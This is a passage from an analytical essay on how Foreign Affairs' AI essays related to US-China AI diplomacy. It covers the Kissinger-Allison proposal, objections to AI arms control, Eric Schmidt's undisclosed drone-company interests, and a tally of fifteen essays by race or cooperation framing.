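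There is also a Track 1.5 series, in which officials meet with outside experts. It began in 2023 and discussed AI at its third meeting in Beijing in August 2026, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). So when Kissinger and Allison proposed an advisory group modelled on Track II diplomacy, they were asking leaders to make official use of something that already existed. The governments have not announced such a group, but they could hear from the experts without one.

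### The essay or its authors?

Kissinger and Allison write in the essay that they had spent two years exploring AI with a group of technology leaders, and that "discussions with key scientists in both governments" had convinced them that an advisory group could work. So they had privately tried out at least part of their argument on people inside both governments before Foreign Affairs published it.

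Kissinger had also called publicly for the United States and China to begin talking about AI, in an interview the Economist published in May 2023. He met Xi that July. If they discussed AI then, Xi heard Kissinger's case three months before Foreign Affairs published it.

Whatever influence the essay had came mostly from its authors' access and reputation. Without the essay, Kissinger could still have spoken to Xi, and both authors could still have called people in the White House. If two unknown professors had published the same text, it would probably have drawn no more attention than the many similar proposals. The magazine's contribution would have been to reach people the authors could not call, such as congressional staff and junior officials, and to make talks with China look respectable to them. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

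Colin Kahl's case raises the same difficulty. He co-wrote "The Real AI Race" for Foreign Affairs in July 2025 and spoke at the Track II talks in Dubai four months later. If Chinese experts took up one of his ideas, they more likely heard it at the talks than read it in the magazine.

Kissinger died on 29 November 2023, two weeks after Biden and Xi met, so his access cannot explain the revival of talks in 2026. Press reports linked the revival to the growing capabilities of new models, especially in cyberattacks. The agreements fit this explanation well, because an incident channel is most useful to governments that expect a model to do something alarming soon. Kissinger and Allison had not suggested such a channel.

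### The May 2026 essay

In May 2026 the magazine published another essay urging the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety. It seems fairly clearly to have followed policy that was already under way. The essay came out in the same month as the Beijing summit, and governments plan the agenda of a state visit well in advance, so it probably did not cause the agreement to talk. It could have affected the September deal four months later, but there is no clear sign that officials took it up. Its influence would also be very hard to trace, because by then former officials, scientists and the Chinese government were all calling for cooperation.

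### The case against AI arms control

Many people in Washington would consider this kind of influence harmful. Their best argument starts from the difficulty that Kissinger and Allison conceded. If neither side can check what the other is doing, an honest country restricts itself and a dishonest one gains. Nuclear history has few examples of this, but biological weapons provide a good one. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, which had no inspections, and then ran an enormous secret programme. AI is closer to biology than to missiles in this respect, because the same laboratories do both harmless and dangerous work.

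Supporters reply that training the most advanced models takes large numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, which inspectors could find and count. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed a version of this in their own essay. Such inspections might work for the biggest training runs, but they would do much less to check how an army uses a finished model, which is what the promise to keep humans involved in military decisions covers.

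A second objection is that the country in the lead has more to lose from limits than the one behind. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times. A third objection is that China will use safety talks to bargain for chips, as its complaints in Geneva suggested. The events of November 2026 count somewhat against both. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in data centres abroad. According to AsiaOne, Trump and Xi still reached their understanding on military AI. Nothing they have announced limits how fast either country can develop AI.

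Opponents also worry that talks will reveal too much, but former American officials told Chow in July 2026 that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weak points. China would also learn about American weaknesses, so this is a good reason to talk only if the United States expects to learn more than it reveals.

These objections are strong against a treaty that restricts AI development, but weak against a voluntary alert channel that requires little of either side. Because the channel is voluntary, though, either side can ignore it. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing refused.

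## The criticism that the magazine amplified industry and the idea of an AI race

Opponents of arms control dislike essays that favour talks with China, but other critics accuse Foreign Affairs of serving the AI and defence industries. They say that the magazine published people with money at stake without telling readers enough about it, and that its essays spread the idea of an AI race. These charges need separate evidence, because a writer's financial interests don't determine whether they favour racing China.

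### Eric Schmidt's drone companies

The disclosure charge rests mainly on *The Dawn of Automated Warfare*, which Foreign Affairs published on 12 August 2025. Eric Schmidt wrote it with Greg Grant of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Schmidt and Grant had been visiting Ukraine since September 2022, and wrote that Ukrainian drones accounted for 90% of destroyed Russian tanks and armoured vehicles and 80% of Russian casualties. They expected software to decide the next phase of the war and thought Ukraine needed more automation to fend off Russian attacks. They recommended that armies everywhere rewrite their doctrine and training, and that the West, especially the United States, keep supporting Ukraine.

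The journalist Peter Byrne (2025) called the essay an "advertorial" for Schmidt's investments, including the drone maker White Stork and Relativity Space, a rocket company with a military contract. Byrne added that Schmidt helps to fund CNAS, Grant's employer. The media watchdog Project Censored published Byrne's article, *AI Warlords and the Military-Industrial Complex*, on 30 October.

Byrne omits the important fact that the essay disclosed an interest. It stated near the start that Schmidt had long invested in defence technology and was "currently an investor in companies supplying drones to Ukraine". There is also no sign that Schmidt paid for the space, as an advertiser would. Calling the essay an "advertorial" is therefore unfair.

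But the disclosure was too vague. On 3 July 2025, less than six weeks before the essay appeared, Schmidt had signed an agreement with Ukraine's defence minister as chief executive of Swift Beat, an American maker of AI-powered drones. The company was to supply Ukraine with hundreds of thousands of drones that year, including interceptors that shoot down other drones, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025). Most readers would take "investor" to mean someone who puts money into a company that other people run. Byrne never mentions Swift Beat, although it is a better example than either company in the article.

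Swift Beat promised to sell to Ukraine at cost, so Schmidt may have made little or nothing on those drones, but a combat record is valuable in other markets. White Stork, which Schmidt started in 2023, has since become Perennial Autonomy. In February 2026 it won a $5.2 million contract from a US military task force to evaluate one of its counter-drone systems, according to DRONELIFE (2026). A far larger award followed, reported in the trade press as *Pentagon Awards $500M to Perennial Autonomy for Counter-Drone Interceptors Proven in Ukraine*. Schmidt could not have disclosed contracts that did not yet exist, and nothing suggests that the essay helped win them. But the contracts show how much an author in his position could gain if the Pentagon took the lessons of Ukraine seriously.

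### How other essays handled it

Schmidt's previous essay on warfare deserved the criticism more. In *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future*, Milley and Schmidt (2024) advised the Pentagon on which kinds of companies to buy from. Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff until 2023, and Schmidt complained that five large contractors had received over 30% of the Defense Department's contract money in 2022, while less than 1% of its contracts in 2023 went to companies backed by venture capital. They wanted these shares to be "far more equal" and predicted that start-ups would design the next generation of cheap drones.

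That advice would have moved public money towards companies like White Stork. The disclosure immediately after it described Schmidt as "a longtime investor in defense technology companies" but did not mention drones. The magazine's author note listed a foundation he chaired, his former jobs at Google and a book he co-wrote. The 2024 essay therefore combined a more direct conflict of interest with a weaker disclosure, and the magazine improved the disclosure a year later.

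Mustafa Suleyman's interest was much easier to see than Schmidt's, because Schmidt's best-known job titles drew attention away from the interest that mattered. Suleyman wrote "The AI Power Paradox" as the head of Inflection AI, so readers who knew this could understand why he might want AI companies to have a seat at international summits.

Other publications have handled disclosure both worse and better. In December 2022 the Atlantic ran an article on military strategy by Schmidt and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. The article did not mention that Schmidt's venture firm invested in military AI or that Work chaired a company selling it, according to Responsible Statecraft's *AI weapons investors get an undisclosed advertorial in the Atlantic*. Noema's introduction to a 2026 interview with Schmidt, Gardels's *AI & Drones*, named Schmidt's ties to White Stork, Swift Beat and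 Relativity Space, a kind of disclosure Foreign Affairs could have made in one sentence.

### The case for publishing people with a stake

Schmidt knows the subject at first hand, partly through his business. He told Gardels that his trips to Ukraine had changed his mind about almost everything he thought he knew about war. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, he set out to build attack drones until Ukrainian officials told him they needed interceptors more urgently. An editor who turned away everyone with a financial interest would lose authors with this kind of knowledge. Knight (2023), in *Eric Schmidt Is Building the Perfect AI War-Fighting Machine*, thought Schmidt might be "uniquely well positioned" to understand the Pentagon's needs, but also that his industry ties raised questions.

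Defenders can also say that readers know who these authors are, which holds for Suleyman but only partly for Schmidt. Most readers of Foreign Affairs would recognise Schmidt as the former head of Google, but he launched White Stork in secret. When Swift Beat signed its agreement with Ukraine, a Ukrainian news site still called the company "covert", in Khomenko's *Ex-Google CEO's Covert Drone Company to Supply Ukraine With AI Weapons*. An argument can also get more attention than it deserves because its authors are famous. Bay (2024), in *Milley and Schmidt Consider Wars of the Future*, expected the authors' names to get the essay noticed, although its main theme was not new.

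Readers of the magazine could at least compare Schmidt's views with others. The American Conservative's *The United States Is Losing the Drone Warfare Competition* noted that two former Biden administration staff members had made a similar case for cheap drones in Foreign Affairs. The air-power analyst Justin Bronk argued the opposite, warning that the United States could lose its slim lead over China in advanced aircraft and ships if it focused too heavily on drones.

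Former officials can also have commercial interests, which critics will miss if they look only for company executives. Michèle Flournoy, once the Pentagon's policy chief, wrote "AI Is Already at War" for the November/December 2023 issue of Foreign Affairs. According to Byrne's article, she also works for the consultancy WestExec Advisors and helps lead Schmidt's foundation, the Special Competitive Studies Project. A Foreign Affairs masthead lists her on the magazine's board of advisers.

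### Who promoted race framing

In the May 2026 Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu described how companies promoted the idea of a race. Much of the article comes from a forthcoming paper that Liu wrote with the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. They date American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

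Companies soon used the fear of falling behind China to argue for policies they favored. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would cause America to fall behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they argued for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said it would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, and cited it to support every proposal.

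Liu names many channels for these messages, including newspaper advertisements, white papers, congressional hearings, a government commission and political donations. Liu also discusses essays that circulated widely online, such as "Machines of Loving Grace" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but doesn't name Foreign Affairs as a channel. This suggests that the companies could spread their messages without the magazine. The magazine may still have amplified them, because Liu was writing about companies, and Schmidt and Ben Buchanan, who both appear in Liu's account, have also written for Foreign Affairs.

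Hearings provide the most direct evidence that companies' arguments reached legislators. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often appealed to hostility between countries and tied unrestricted AI development to American values. Several senators then made the same connection, but some may have believed it already, so the fact that they spoke after the witnesses doesn't prove that the witnesses persuaded them.

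Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). He means a race to build superhuman AI, which China could stay out of while competing hard in chips, robots and weapons. Liu's main evidence is that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI plan, never mentions artificial general intelligence. The case is less clear, however, because China promises in its latest five-year plan to explore ways of developing general AI, and Hannas and Chang had warned the Senate about Chinese efforts to reach it.

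"US-associated actors" also includes people outside the industry. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, found that officials and policy pundits largely drove the cold-war framing because they saw AI as vital to national security. It attributes the point about commercial interests to the narrative's critics. Companies probably strengthened the fear, but people in national security had their own reasons for it.

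### A count of 15 essays

A count of the magazine's AI essays can test both charges. The list below covers 15 essays from 2023 to 2026. Nine have already appeared in this account: the seven in the opening table and Schmidt's two essays on warfare. The other six are:

- Flournoy's "AI Is Already at War".
- Paul Scharre's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, which is about autonomous weapons.
- Horowitz and Plumb's *What America Gets Wrong About the AI Race*, which accepts the race and disputes how to win it.
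- Colin Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026).
- Winter-Levy and Leicht's *The AI Divide* (2026), about the countries that US-Chinese competition could leave behind.
- Sebastian Mallaby's essay on an "AI trilemma", which a Council on Foreign Relations podcast describes as a choice between innovation, security and public reassurance.

An essay counts as a company essay if at least one author ran, or had run, a technology company. The next row covers the remaining essays that had a former senior official as an author, and the think-tank row covers the rest. No essay had only scholars as authors.

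| Authors | Race | Cooperation | Sceptical of the race | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Schmidt; Milley and Schmidt | Bremmer and Suleyman | None | Schmidt and Grant | 4 |
| Former official | Horowitz and Plumb; Kahl and Mitre; Buchanan and Collins | Kissinger and Allison | Kahl | Flournoy; Sullivan and Feldman | 7 |
| Think tank | None | None | Toner, Xiao and Ding | Scharre; Winter-Levy and Leicht; Mallaby | 4 |
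| **Total** | **5** | **2** | **2** | **6** | **15** |

Company authors wrote or co-wrote four of the essays, about a quarter of the total, and Schmidt wrote or co-wrote three of those. This suggests that the magazine gave a platform to Schmidt more than to the industry as a whole. A third of the essays framed AI as a race, and former officials wrote most of those. The subtitle of *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025), for example, refers to what America needs to "win the innovation race".

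These numbers are rough. The list comes from open web pages rather than the magazine's index, so it is certainly incomplete, and a few more essays could change the proportions. Some essays were also hard to classify. Moving the essays by Flournoy, by Mallaby, and by Schmidt and Grant into the race column would raise it to eight, just over half. The count omits the May 2026 essay on cooperating with China, which would raise the cooperation column to three. Jenny Xiao was a venture investor, and counting hers as a company essay would raise that total to five, though she argued for regulation.

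Several authors are also hard to place in a single camp. Six months after "The Real AI Race", Kahl published "The Myth of the AI Race", which called the idea of a single finish line misleading because the United States and China are not converging on the same path to leadership in AI. Milley and Schmidt wanted America to adapt faster than its adversaries but also called its talks with China on AI "essential".

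Schmidt's other work is just as mixed. In March 2025 he and two co-authors warned against treating AI as an all-or-nothing battle for dominance, according to Fortune (2025). That year, Byrne points out, his foundation also urged the government to organise Manhattan Project-style programmes to develop general AI.

### Did the magazine start the race talk?

Foreign Affairs did not originate the idea of an AI race. Helen Toner's first essay for the magazine, written with Remco Zwetsloot and Jeffrey Ding in 2018, was already a reply to it. They noted that a Google search for "AI arms race" would have found fewer than 300 results before 2016, compared with more than 50,000 when they wrote. The Intercept (2019) mocked a news article that compared China's AI plans to Sputnik, and called such alarm typical of the national discussion.

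By 2021 the idea of an AI race had official backing. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 and Schmidt chaired, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Its report called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. Schmidt also testified to senators that February about America's technological leadership (*Emerging Technologies and Defense*, 2021). The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, months before Schmidt's "Innovation Power" began the magazine's run of AI essays.

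The commission shows what officials in Washington believed before the essays, but not that they reached this view without the industry's help. Transformer describes the commission as "stacked with industry insiders". If Schmidt spread the idea of an AI race among officials, he did it mainly through the commission, which had a staff and a mandate from Congress, and he did not need a magazine to give him credibility.

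The essays mostly reflected what Washington already thought. In August 2022, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) described that consensus in Foreign Affairs, writing that AI discussions in policy circles "invariably pit China against the United States". The magazine may still have made the idea of a race more respectable to readers who did not follow technology, especially when former officials wrote the essays. Nobody has measured this effect, and the earlier count of congressional testimony does not support it, since it found no citations of the essays.
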